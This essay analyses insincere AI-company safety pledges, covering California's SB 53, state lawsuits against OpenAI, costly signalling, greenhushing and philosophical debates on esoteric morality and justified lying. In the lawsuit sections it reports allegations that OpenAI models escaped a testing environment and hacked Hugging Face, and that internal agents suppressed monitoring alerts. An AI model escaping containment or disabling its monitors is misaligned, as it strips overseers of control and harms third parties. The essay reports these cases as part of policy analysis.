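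Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it has broken the law, and the state doesn't need to find an engineer who relied on it. The law also protects employees responsible for handling serious risks if they report violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. That should make exposure more likely, because these employees are best placed to know about violations.

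However, the penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good faith. If the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, a false statement is profitable on average whenever it brings in more than $100,000, and a large developer can easily gain more than that from one contract. The company would also face bad publicity and awkward questions from the state's lawyers, which may deter it more than the fine does.

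SB 53 mostly lets each company decide what to put in its framework. A developer that writes "we may consider pausing" can comply without ever pausing. It can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to prevent companies from lying about their policies than to make those policies strict.

### The suits against OpenAI

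On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI led people to believe that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages self-harm. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children, keeps improving them and works with outside experts. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). None of the allegations had been proved when these reports were published.

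California followed with a suit on 16 November over an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were getting out. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

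The assurance about testing is a claim about present practice, so a court can compare it with what OpenAI was doing. That makes it a stronger basis for a case than most corporate statements about safety. Florida, which sued in June, quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", but OpenAI could reasonably answer that this phrase is puffery.

Florida also relies on the pledge to give a safety team 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. If so, OpenAI apparently made little effort to deliver, which resembles several items on Ayres and Klass's list. But the allegation comes from a magazine article based on interviews, and the complaint dates the pledge to 2022, a year too early. Florida's law covers deception in "trade or commerce",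 so the state may also have to show that a promise about an internal research team affected what customers bought.

The size of any penalty is hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI would owe $2.5 billion if a court counted a million misled customers separately, but only $2,500 if it counted one misleading announcement. California also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue and change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

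### Four kinds of costly signal

A sincere company can show that it means what it says without waiting for a lawsuit. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes four ways a signal can be costly.

| Kind | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it goes back on its word | A public commitment to test every model |
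| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification by outsiders |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research into models that people can understand more easily |

Spending money on a commitment is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less willing to spend it. Suppose that a testing facility costs $80 million and improves a company's reputation by $60 million. A company that plans to ignore the results loses $20 million by building it. A company that plans to use them might also avoid $50 million in accident costs, for a net gain of $30 million. Only the second company has a financial reason to build the facility, so outsiders can tell the two apart. If the facility cost only $40 million, both would build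 it and outsiders couldn't tell which company was sincere.

Public commitments belong in the first row only if somebody will punish the company for breaking them, and the record of missed carbon targets suggests that often nobody does. Instalment costs seem more useful for a pledge that may not fall due for years, because a company that stops paying them reveals that something has changed.

Even behaviour that costs a company money can have several explanations. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay as a sign of restraint, but a sceptic could suppose that Claude wasn't ready. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and she annoyed its chief executive, Sam Altman, by comparing Anthropic favourably with OpenAI.

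### Evaluators and auditors

Outside verification is most useful when the outsider can contradict the company in public. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, publicly contradicted Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic had given METR internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

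Few companies would invite that kind of embarrassment if they only wanted to look responsible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The argument is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. An evaluator who can tell outsiders how close a company is to a threshold may not be able to tell them what its directors will do there, and this assessment did not show whether Anthropic would stop a dangerous model.

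Audits are about to become more common. In a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors have to check.

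The accord could still achieve a lot if the standards are strict and the auditors publish their findings. But in the chemical industry, auditors mostly checked management systems and made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Legislators have also hesitated to make audits compulsory. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

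### Greenhushing

Companies that fear accusations of greenwashing can keep quiet about their environmental goals or achievements, a practice called greenhushing. In *Greenhushing*, Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond (2017) compared what 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District did for sustainability with what they put on their websites. The businesses mentioned only 30 per cent of their actions. This is good evidence that companies under-report good conduct, but weaker evidence that penalties cause it, since the owners seem to have worried mainly about making guests feel guilty on holiday.

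In *Greenwash*, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) use an economic model to show how penalties could have this effect. A company in the model can disclose its environmental successes and hide its failures, but activists may investigate and punish it for doing so. Stronger pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some companies to disclose less, because a company that says nothing about its successes can't be accused of disclosing selectively.

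Surveys suggest that the risk of silence is real. In 2022, the climate consultancy South Pole found that about a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. The figure is only suggestive, because South Pole sells advice on such targets and the companies may have had reasons other than fear of criticism.

AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. In its suit against OpenAI, California cites the company's admission that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state is entitled to use this evidence, and it also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. But another developer's lawyers might conclude that not publishing such findings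 is safer. The ban on misleading statements raises the same concern, according to the discussion in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, because it could encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

Such silence would be worse than silence about hotel towels, because if a company discovers that its models can disable their monitors, other companies and governments need to know. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Companies have much less reason to stay silent to avoid a penalty when the law also punishes silence.

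### Overused accusations

Critics can have the same effect even without legal penalties. In *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, Hallsworth, a behavioural scientist who has advised several governments, argues that condemning every small inconsistency eventually makes the charge of hypocrisy meaningless. Hallsworth fears that nobody will care about being called a hypocrite. People who openly do whatever they like would then have an advantage over people who have ideals and sometimes fail to meet them.

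He applies the argument to politics in *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot*, an extract from his book published in Behavioral Scientist. Democratic politicians have to satisfy groups that want different things, so some inconsistency is inevitable. If voters attack every inconsistency, decent people who know their own faults may stay out of politics, leaving it to people who don't notice their faults or don't mind them. Voters may also turn to a politician who claims to be free of hypocrisy and can't live up to that claim. Attention to personal lapses also distracts people from institutions that let powerful groups follow different rules.

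Hallsworth would go after hypocrites whose double standards harm people, such as politicians who broke the pandemic rules they had imposed on everyone else. He would go easier on people and companies that genuinely try to improve but fail, and would tolerate some harmless showing off.

His argument is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than data on whether accusations increase cynicism. Huppert's experiments give some reason for doubt, since participants still preferred politicians who had endorsed absolute honesty, and then lied, over those who had openly defended some lying. People may judge open cynicism more harshly than he expects. His advice is also hard to apply to companies, because outsiders often can't tell which ones are genuinely trying.

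If journalists write only about broken promises, an AI company that has published no safety framework will get better coverage than one that has. They can correct for this by also reporting what each company has refused to promise.

### Punishing false pledges without punishing ambition

A rule that punishes companies for missing their targets would discourage ambitious targets most. Suppose a company can certainly cut its emissions by 20 per cent. If it tries for 50 per cent, it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and will otherwise manage 35 per cent, so its expected cut is 44 per cent. If it faces a large fine for missing its target, it will announce 20 per cent and may then do no more than that. In that case, the fine would have reduced the expected cut by more than half.

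The European rule handles this better by focusing on the plan. The company can announce 50 per cent if it has a realistic plan to get there and lets an outsider check its progress. An insincere company can also hire consultants to write an impressive plan, but it will find it harder to satisfy an independent expert every year without spending the money to carry it out.

Companies can also protect themselves by saying how sure they are. Ayres and Klass would let a speaker state the odds that he will keep a promise, or say that he might not, so that nobody could accuse him of implying more. But no disclaimer would excuse someone who makes a promise while planning to break it. They also want criminal convictions to require exceptionally strong proof of such a plan, because weaker standards might frighten honest people away from making promises. Under these rules, "We aim to stop at this threshold,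 but we may not if a rival is about to pass it" would be a lawful and fairly honest statement. It would also sound worse than a rival's flat "we will stop", so companies will have little reason to be this candid unless somebody punishes the rival for lying.

SB 53 rightly makes an exception for good-faith mistakes in how a company describes its compliance. But it also penalises a company for failing to comply with its own framework, without that exception. The more a company promises in its framework, the more ways it can break the law. It can reduce this risk by writing a weaker framework, or by weakening its existing one before a promise becomes difficult to keep.

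Legislators could remove much of the incentive to avoid making promises by setting a minimum standard for all large developers and penalising those that fall below it, whether or not they have promised to meet it. Beyond that minimum, they could penalise companies for lying about their plans or hiding a change of mind, but not for trying something difficult and failing. Companies would still have some reason to be cautious about what they promise, because a court can mistake failure for fraud.

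## Whether good outcomes justify the insincerity

Rules against false pledges assume that such pledges usually do more harm than good, but a company might think its own pledge an exception. Its directors promise to stop training at a danger threshold and don't intend to stop. They expect the promise to encourage rivals, strengthen their own safety team and give journalists something to quote against them, and they conclude that they were right to make it. That conclusion needs four premises:

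1. The pledge does more good than harm.
2. No honest alternative would do as well.
3. The gain outweighs the wrong to the people whom the pledge deceives.
4. The directors are entitled to make that trade on those people's behalf.

Defenders of useful hypocrisy tend to argue only that it does more good than harm. If that's true, we may be glad that the pledge exists, but it doesn't follow that the directors were right to make it.

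### Adding up the good and the harm

The evidence on empty commitments is too patchy to put real figures on their benefits and harms, but invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. A simple formula is

value = *qB* − *rL* − *T*

Here *q* is the chance that outsiders enforce the pledge, and *B* is the benefit if they do. The chance that the pledge displaces a binding rule is *r*, and *L* is the loss if it does. *T* is the harm from lost trust in other companies' pledges. If *B* is 100, *L* is 200 and *T* is 5, the results look like this:

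| | *q* | *r* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 |
| The pledge is twice as likely to displace a law | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 − 40 − 5 = −15 |
| Outsiders are twice as likely to enforce it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 − 20 − 5 = 35 |
| Nobody enforces it | 0 | 0.1 | 0 − 20 − 5 = −25 |

In the starting case, the pledge stops being worthwhile once the chance of displacing a law reaches 12.5 per cent. Nobody can tell whether a pledge has a 10 or a 13 per cent chance of displacing a law, so a board that calculates +5 doesn't know whether its pledge does any good.

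The two chances also tend to rise together. A bold, specific promise is easier for critics to enforce, but it is also more likely to persuade legislators that they needn't act. *B* should exclude any benefit a law would have brought anyway, so the pledge is less valuable where a law is likely to pass.

An insincere pledge looks best when there is no law for it to displace. In that situation *r* is zero, and the starting case is worth 25. But companies then have less reason to make such pledges, since they often make them to prevent a law.

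### The honest alternatives

The insincere pledge has to be better than the honest alternatives as well as better than silence. The company could instead make a modest pledge that it fully intends to keep, such as publishing the results of every danger test within 30 days. If this honest pledge is worth 10, it beats the insincere one whether that is worth +5 or −15. With the other numbers as in the starting case, the insincere pledge would do better only if outsiders had more than a 35 per cent chance of enforcing it.

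A more obvious alternative is to make the same bold promise and mean it. The directors decide whether training stops, so they don't have to rely on a 30 per cent chance that somebody will force them to stop it. Even if a sincere board backed down half the time, and reduced trust in other companies just as much, the formula would give 50 − 20 − 5 = 25.

If the directors believe stopping would be a mistake because their rivals would carry on, they can't count their own stopping as a benefit of the pledge. If they think stopping would be good for the world but too expensive for the company, they are being insincere for the sake of money and using the public benefit as an excuse.

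They could point out that in the table an insincere pledge does well when enforcement is likely, with a value of 35 when *q* is 0.6. But a board that expects outsiders to make it stop has good reason to plan to stop, and once it has decided to, its pledge is no longer insincere. The argument from good outcomes is therefore rather unstable for anyone who controls whether the company keeps its word, because the more confident they are that the pledge will work, the less reason they have to make it insincerely.

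It is easier to defend someone who doesn't have that control. Imagine a safety officer who drafts a strict pledge, knowing that the directors will sign it for the publicity and forget about it. She hopes to hold them to it later. She can't make them mean it, and they would refuse to sign a more modest promise that outsiders could easily check. She is helping the company mislead people, but she may have no honest alternative that would do as much good. She can also reduce the harm by warning legislators not to drop their bill.

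### The wrong to the people deceived

The formula includes the trust that honest companies lose, but not the wrong of deceiving someone. Hazlett, in *Truthfulness without Truth*, argues that lying is always bad to some extent, even when the lie is permissible and helps the person who believes it. His example is Karen, a tennis player with bad nerves who will play embarrassingly badly unless she believes, wrongly, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. Hazlett thinks you may tell her that they are. But you would rather give her confidence without lying, which suggests that something about the lie is bad apart from its effects. He considers a lie a kind of false promise and an offence against the person you tell it to.

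If this wrong has any weight, a small benefit may not outweigh it. A weight of just 6 on the same scale would turn the starting case negative. The people who benefit are also not the people who are wronged. Making strangers a little safer doesn't compensate an engineer who took a lower salary because she believed the pledge.

Some people agree to be deceived. Patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo, and poker players expect one another to bluff. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask for consent. But a company takes weeks to draft a safety pledge, and nobody has authorised its directors to mislead legislators for the public's good.

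The directors also lack information that only other people can give them. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, argues that we can't tell whether a burden is justified without consulting those who bear it, partly because how bad a burden is depends in part on how it feels to them. He also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's claim that people can't know what parenthood is like until they become parents. Cholbi doesn't think anyone's judgement of their own burdens is final. Dickens's Scrooge finds ordinary moral demands excessive and is plainly wrong, but even his opinion is evidence about whether those demands are justified.

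Cholbi argues against moral theories that some people ought not to know about, rather than against single lies. Still, the argument seems to apply to a board that decides how much extra risk the public should accept in return for the possible benefits of a false pledge. The directors could survey people's attitudes to risk, but they couldn't ask whether people would accept this trade-off without revealing their plan.

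### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

An act consequentialist holds that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. With the invented numbers, she would reject the insincere pledge because the honest one does more good. But if an insincere pledge had the best consequences, she would have to approve of it. She would probably approve of hiding the insincerity too, since the pledge would work less well if everybody knew.

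The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought harder about this problem than most other utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce. In *Methods of Ethics*, he begins with an easy exception to the rule against lying, in which a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. The man can happily let everyone else do the same, because although the lies may make people distrust all such answers, that only helps keep ballots secret.

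A board can't say the same about its insincere pledge, because the pledge relies on other companies' honesty. Sidgwick thinks that relying on others to behave differently is sometimes permissible. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. People are free to be celibate because enough others will want children even if everyone agrees that celibacy is permissible. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, and that belief would fade if everyone thought they could lie whenever they liked.

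Sidgwick concludes that a conscientious person could very rarely justify a lie by its good outcomes. In those rare cases, it may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly, a view philosophers call esoteric morality. He adds that the doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", because most people would use it badly.

He also gives two reasons why ordinary people dislike the idea. Public disapproval can't restrain conduct that nobody knows about, and concealment damages a person's habit of telling the truth. Both are serious worries for a company. Directors who get used to hiding their intentions from legislators may start hiding test results from their own staff.

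Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether esoteric morality could help with climate change, where no one person's emissions seem either necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. An act consequentialist who believes this may have a good reason not to tell people who are trying to cut their emissions.

### Government House

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams calls Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The view divides society into a small class who know the real justification for moral rules and a large class who simply follow them. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) doubt that many utilitarians would welcome such an arrangement.

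Besides the snobbery, Williams objects that loyalty and truthfulness work only if the people who have them value them for their own sake, while the theorist sees them as tools for producing good results. If the ordinary people came to see their own honesty the same way, it might stop working. Some later utilitarians combine both outlooks in one person, who calculates when there is time to reflect and follows simple rules otherwise. Williams thinks this person would need a kind of deliberate forgetting to keep the calculations from weakening their commitment to the rules.

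A company can avoid that difficulty by putting the two outlooks in different departments. Its safety team believes in the pledge and builds the tests, while its directors see that belief as useful for recruitment, or perhaps as something that may one day force them to behave well. The second attitude is kinder, but in both cases the directors are managing the safety team when they ought to be consulting it.

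De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) defend Sidgwick in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a 2010 English article. In one of their examples, a deserter facing life in prison begs a general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two trustworthy people know what he did, so the general quietly gives him a job behind the lines and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if other soldiers knew that fathers could desert without punishment. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may still have acted rightly, provided that nobody finds out.

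They also accept much harsher conclusions. They agree that a surgeon would be right to kill a patient during a brain operation and use his organs to save four others if she could be certain of perfect secrecy, although nobody should recommend it. They think our horror at the case is useful because, in real life, doctors are fallible and patients need to trust them.

The general is easier to sympathize with than an insincere board. He gains nothing, and he needs only a few people to keep quiet. A board profits from its secret and may have to keep it for years from lawyers, new directors and staff who might leave for a rival. It also needs outsiders to learn enough about the company's conduct to enforce the pledge without discovering that the directors never meant it, and the same files may contain evidence of both.

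De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves give five reasons why consequentialists should usually favour openness. A shared moral code builds trust, open discussion exposes mistakes, and elites easily convince themselves that their privileges benefit everyone. Adults also have to teach children morality in public. Most people want others to be honest with them, and on some versions of utilitarianism it is bad to frustrate that wish even if they never find out. All five reasons count against an insincere pledge, although none shows that it must be wrong.

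One drawback of defending secrecy is that others may doubt the defender's sincerity, as happened to Singer. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a debate in which Singer, who once argued that people should give away all their surplus wealth, suggested a rough target of 10 per cent of income. Caplan found the article on secrecy and decided that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation for the greater good. One reader answered that Singer had only changed his emphasis. The reader may well be right, but Singer would find that hard to prove, because he could recommend 10 per cent in the same words whether or not he meant it. A company known to approve of useful lies would have the same trouble with every statement it made.

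### Plans that couldn't survive being announced

Many philosophers hold that moral principles must be ones that people could acknowledge openly. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) derives this publicity condition from the idea of a fair agreement. The people choosing the principles that will govern them understand that everyone will know what those principles are, so they can't choose a principle that works only while most people are ignorant of it.

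De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that denying that secret principles count as moral settles a real moral question by definition, since someone can still sensibly ask whether a secret act would be right. They accept that a person must be willing to let others do the same in similar circumstances, but they count the secrecy as one of those circumstances.

That is a fair reply to someone who relies on a definition. But publicity also has a practical justification, because people can't object to a plan they don't know about. A board might try to satisfy the condition with a harmless-sounding principle, such as "make whichever pledge does the most good". If the company announced this principle, legislators would realise that its pledges might be false and would stop relying on them.

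Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and "We will promise to stop so that legislators drop the bill, and then carry on" clearly fails this test. The test requires some care, because a police raid would also fail if officers announced it the day before, but a town can openly decide to use unmarked police cars without publishing where they will be.

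In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok turned publicity into a practical procedure. Anyone considering a lie should first look for an honest alternative, then weigh the moral reasons for and against lying, and then ask whether the lie could be justified to a public of reasonable people, which must include people who would side with the deceived. She thought liars were poor judges of their own excuses and that consulting one's conscience or a few friends wasn't enough.

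Such a public might approve of an undercover officer who lies to join a criminal gang. It probably wouldn't approve of safety pledges that companies don't mean, since it could ask for honest pledges and someone to enforce them. The safety officer who traps her own directors has a better chance of approval, particularly if she first tried to persuade them openly and they refused.

Kantians can judge an insincere commitment without knowing its results, because they think the wrong lies in making the false promise. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Many later Kantians disagree, because the murderer wants to use an honest answer to commit the murder. But legislators who ask whether a company will stop training a dangerous model aren't seeking the answer to harm anyone, so this view doesn't excuse the directors for lying to them.

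### A rule for everybody, with an exception for disasters

Goodin (2010) points out in *Government house utilitarianism* that an objection can be devastating to one kind of utilitarianism but not apply to another. A rule consequentialist can reject Sidgwick's defense of secrecy and still care about results. In Brad Hooker's version, people should follow the moral code that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted it.

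A rule that allowed companies to make insincere pledges whenever they expected good results would do badly on this test. Companies couldn't rely on one another's word, and two developers who would both stop if they trusted each other would both carry on. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them can make agreements that people who weigh the gain each time cannot.

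Hooker rejects special rules for an elite even in an extreme case. He imagines a million people who can understand only very simple rules and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. He thinks the genius should follow the simple rules too, unless following them would lead to disaster.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer turn this exception against Hooker. They imagine that the million people are soldiers who will defend their country only if they believe they must never leave their posts without orders. The genius correctly sees that his position is hopeless and escapes. A television crew asks him why he left. An honest answer would encourage the other soldiers to use their own judgement, and the country would fall. He has to lie to prevent this, so Hooker must sometimes permit the secrecy he condemns. In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Hooker points out that de Lazari-Radek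 and Singer accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in theory.

If a rule against insincere pledges allows exceptions to prevent catastrophe, AI companies could easily use the exception to avoid the rule altogether. Their safety pledges are about catastrophes, so a board can describe almost any deception as necessary to prevent one. It might say that the lie kept a careful company in the lead, or protected it from a badly written law. A sensible rule consequentialist would word the exception with such boards in mind. Allowing a board to break the rule only when independent experts confirm an emergency would probably have better results than letting it decide alone.

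### A wrong that leaves a debt

The British philosopher W. D. Ross took a position between Kant's and the act consequentialist's. He held that a more important duty can outweigh the duty to keep a promise. If you miss an appointment to help the victims of an accident, you do the right thing, but you still owe something to the person who waited for you. Similarly, a company's false pledge might be justified by its benefits but still be a wrong that the company has to make up for.

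Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave a political example in a 1973 essay on "dirty hands". A decent candidate can win an election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thinks the candidate may be right to make the deal but should also feel guilty about it. Voters have reason to want a politician who does such things reluctantly and knows they are wrong.

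Philosophers call what remains after a justified wrong "moral residue", and they disagree about when any remains. Hazlett reports that Williams saw no reason to be troubled at all by lying to the murderer at the door. Hazlett thinks you should still regret the lie, if only by wishing you could have made the murderer leave without lying. A board doesn't need to settle that dispute, because legislators, unlike the murderer, were entitled to an honest answer.

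A company can easily express regret, so a debt should require more than a letter of regret from the chief executive. The company would have to tell the people it misled the truth as soon as it could, compensate those who lost something by believing it, and accept any legal penalty. If the pledge took the place of a law, the company should lobby for that law. A board that wouldn't have made the pledge on these terms was probably not acting for the public's benefit.

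This view is attractive because it admits that a lie can prevent something terrible but still counts the lie as a wrong. However, people can also use it as an excuse. Walzer's candidate acts for a cause and cannot win without doing wrong. His position differs from that of directors who hold shares in the company and could have made an honest pledge. An act consequentialist would say that regret matters only for its effects, though she may still welcome it if it makes people less willing to lie again.

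### Biased estimates and lucky results

The people who estimate the benefits of an insincere pledge usually gain from making it. Sidgwick noticed that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule for itself, it has mostly done so "for the convenience of individuals" rather than for the good of the community. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine colonial administrators who discuss how best to govern people they never consult, and who come to believe that whatever suits the empire must be right.

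Small errors in estimating the chances can make a harmful pledge look beneficial. If the true chances are 30 per cent for enforcement and 20 per cent for displacing a law, the pledge is worth −15. Directors who put them at 40 and 10 per cent will value it at +15. Each estimate is off by only ten percentage points, in the direction an optimistic person would err.

Even unselfish boards can collectively make insincere pledges that do more harm than good. Imagine that an insincere pledge is worth −5 to the world at each of many companies. Half of the boards estimate this correctly, a quarter guess 10 too low, and a quarter guess 10 too high, to get +5. Their average estimate is right, but only the boards that guess too high go ahead, so every insincere pledge made for the public good is a mistake. A board should therefore trust its own calculation only if the estimated benefit is well above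 +5.

Some of these boards will be lucky. If a pledge has a 30 per cent chance of being enforced by outsiders and a 20 per cent chance of displacing a law, and the two are independent, there is a 24 per cent chance that it is enforced without displacing a law. Nearly a quarter of the boards that made this bad bet could therefore point afterwards to a large benefit and almost no harm.

Williams and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" in the 1970s for cases in which our moral judgement of people depends on things they don't control. If two people drive home drunk and one hits a child who runs into the road, most people blame that driver more, although the other was just as reckless. People seem less willing to excuse someone because of good luck. If a drunk driver swerved off the road and knocked down an escaping gunman, we would be glad the gunman was stopped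 but would still take away the driver's licence.

An insincere board that ends up pausing should be judged similarly. The staff who threatened to resign deserve the credit for the pause, and the directors deserve the same criticism as if they had gone ahead. Thomas Hobbes made the related point that people who break promises and get away with it may still have acted foolishly, because we should judge a decision by the results someone could expect, not by how it turned out.

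Kant held that a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie, even if he couldn't have foreseen it. That seems too harsh as a general rule. But a company that deceives people for their own good has chosen to take a risk on their behalf, so it has little ground to complain if they blame it for a bad outcome, even one that was partly bad luck.

### Three separate questions

We can ask separately whether a speaker may make an insincere pledge, whether others should welcome it, and whether rules should allow it. The answers can differ widely. Sidgwick thought it might be best for one person to do something and for everyone else to blame him for it. In his example, some rebellions are morally necessary, but a society that didn't condemn and punish rebels would have far too many of them.

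A speaker can choose any honest alternative to an insincere commitment, and directors can always decide to mean what they say. None of the theories discussed here gives much support to directors who could mean it but prefer not to. A consequentialist might defend the safety officer who can't change the directors' minds, as might someone who thinks justified deception leaves a moral debt. A strict Kantian would still object to her part in misleading people.

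Other people face a different choice, because the company has already made the pledge when they hear of it. They can influence both the chance of enforcement and the chance that the pledge displaces a law. If legislators carry on with their bill, *r* falls to zero, and if campaigners and staff raise *q* to 0.5, the same insincere pledge is worth 50 − 0 − 5 = 45. They can hold the company to its pledge without believing it, and they can be open about doing so. A policy of "Anyone may sign, we won't ask whether you mean it, and we will check what you do" would pass both Rawls's condition and Bok's test, both of which the directors' own plan fails.

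Proof of insincerity is harder to handle. A journalist might obtain minutes showing that a company's directors never meant a pledge that is doing some good, perhaps because rivals have copied it. Publishing the minutes could lead the rivals to drop out. But if she keeps quiet, legislators will go on relying on a promise she knows is empty, and the company's safety team won't realise that it needs to prepare to fight for it. She should normally publish. The pledge's benefits depend on people enforcing it, and they can do that better if they know the directors never meant it.

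Rule-makers can't judge each pledge by its eventual results. They have to write one rule for the honest, the greedy and the sincerely mistaken, and all three will try to use any exception for beneficial deception. They needn't test motives before admitting members to a voluntary standard, since even cynical members may end up complying. But they can penalise companies that mislead the public about their intentions. A safety officer who tricks her directors into a pledge that later prevents a disaster may deserve leniency from a judge, but legislators would be unwise to write her excuse into the law, because the directors would use it too.
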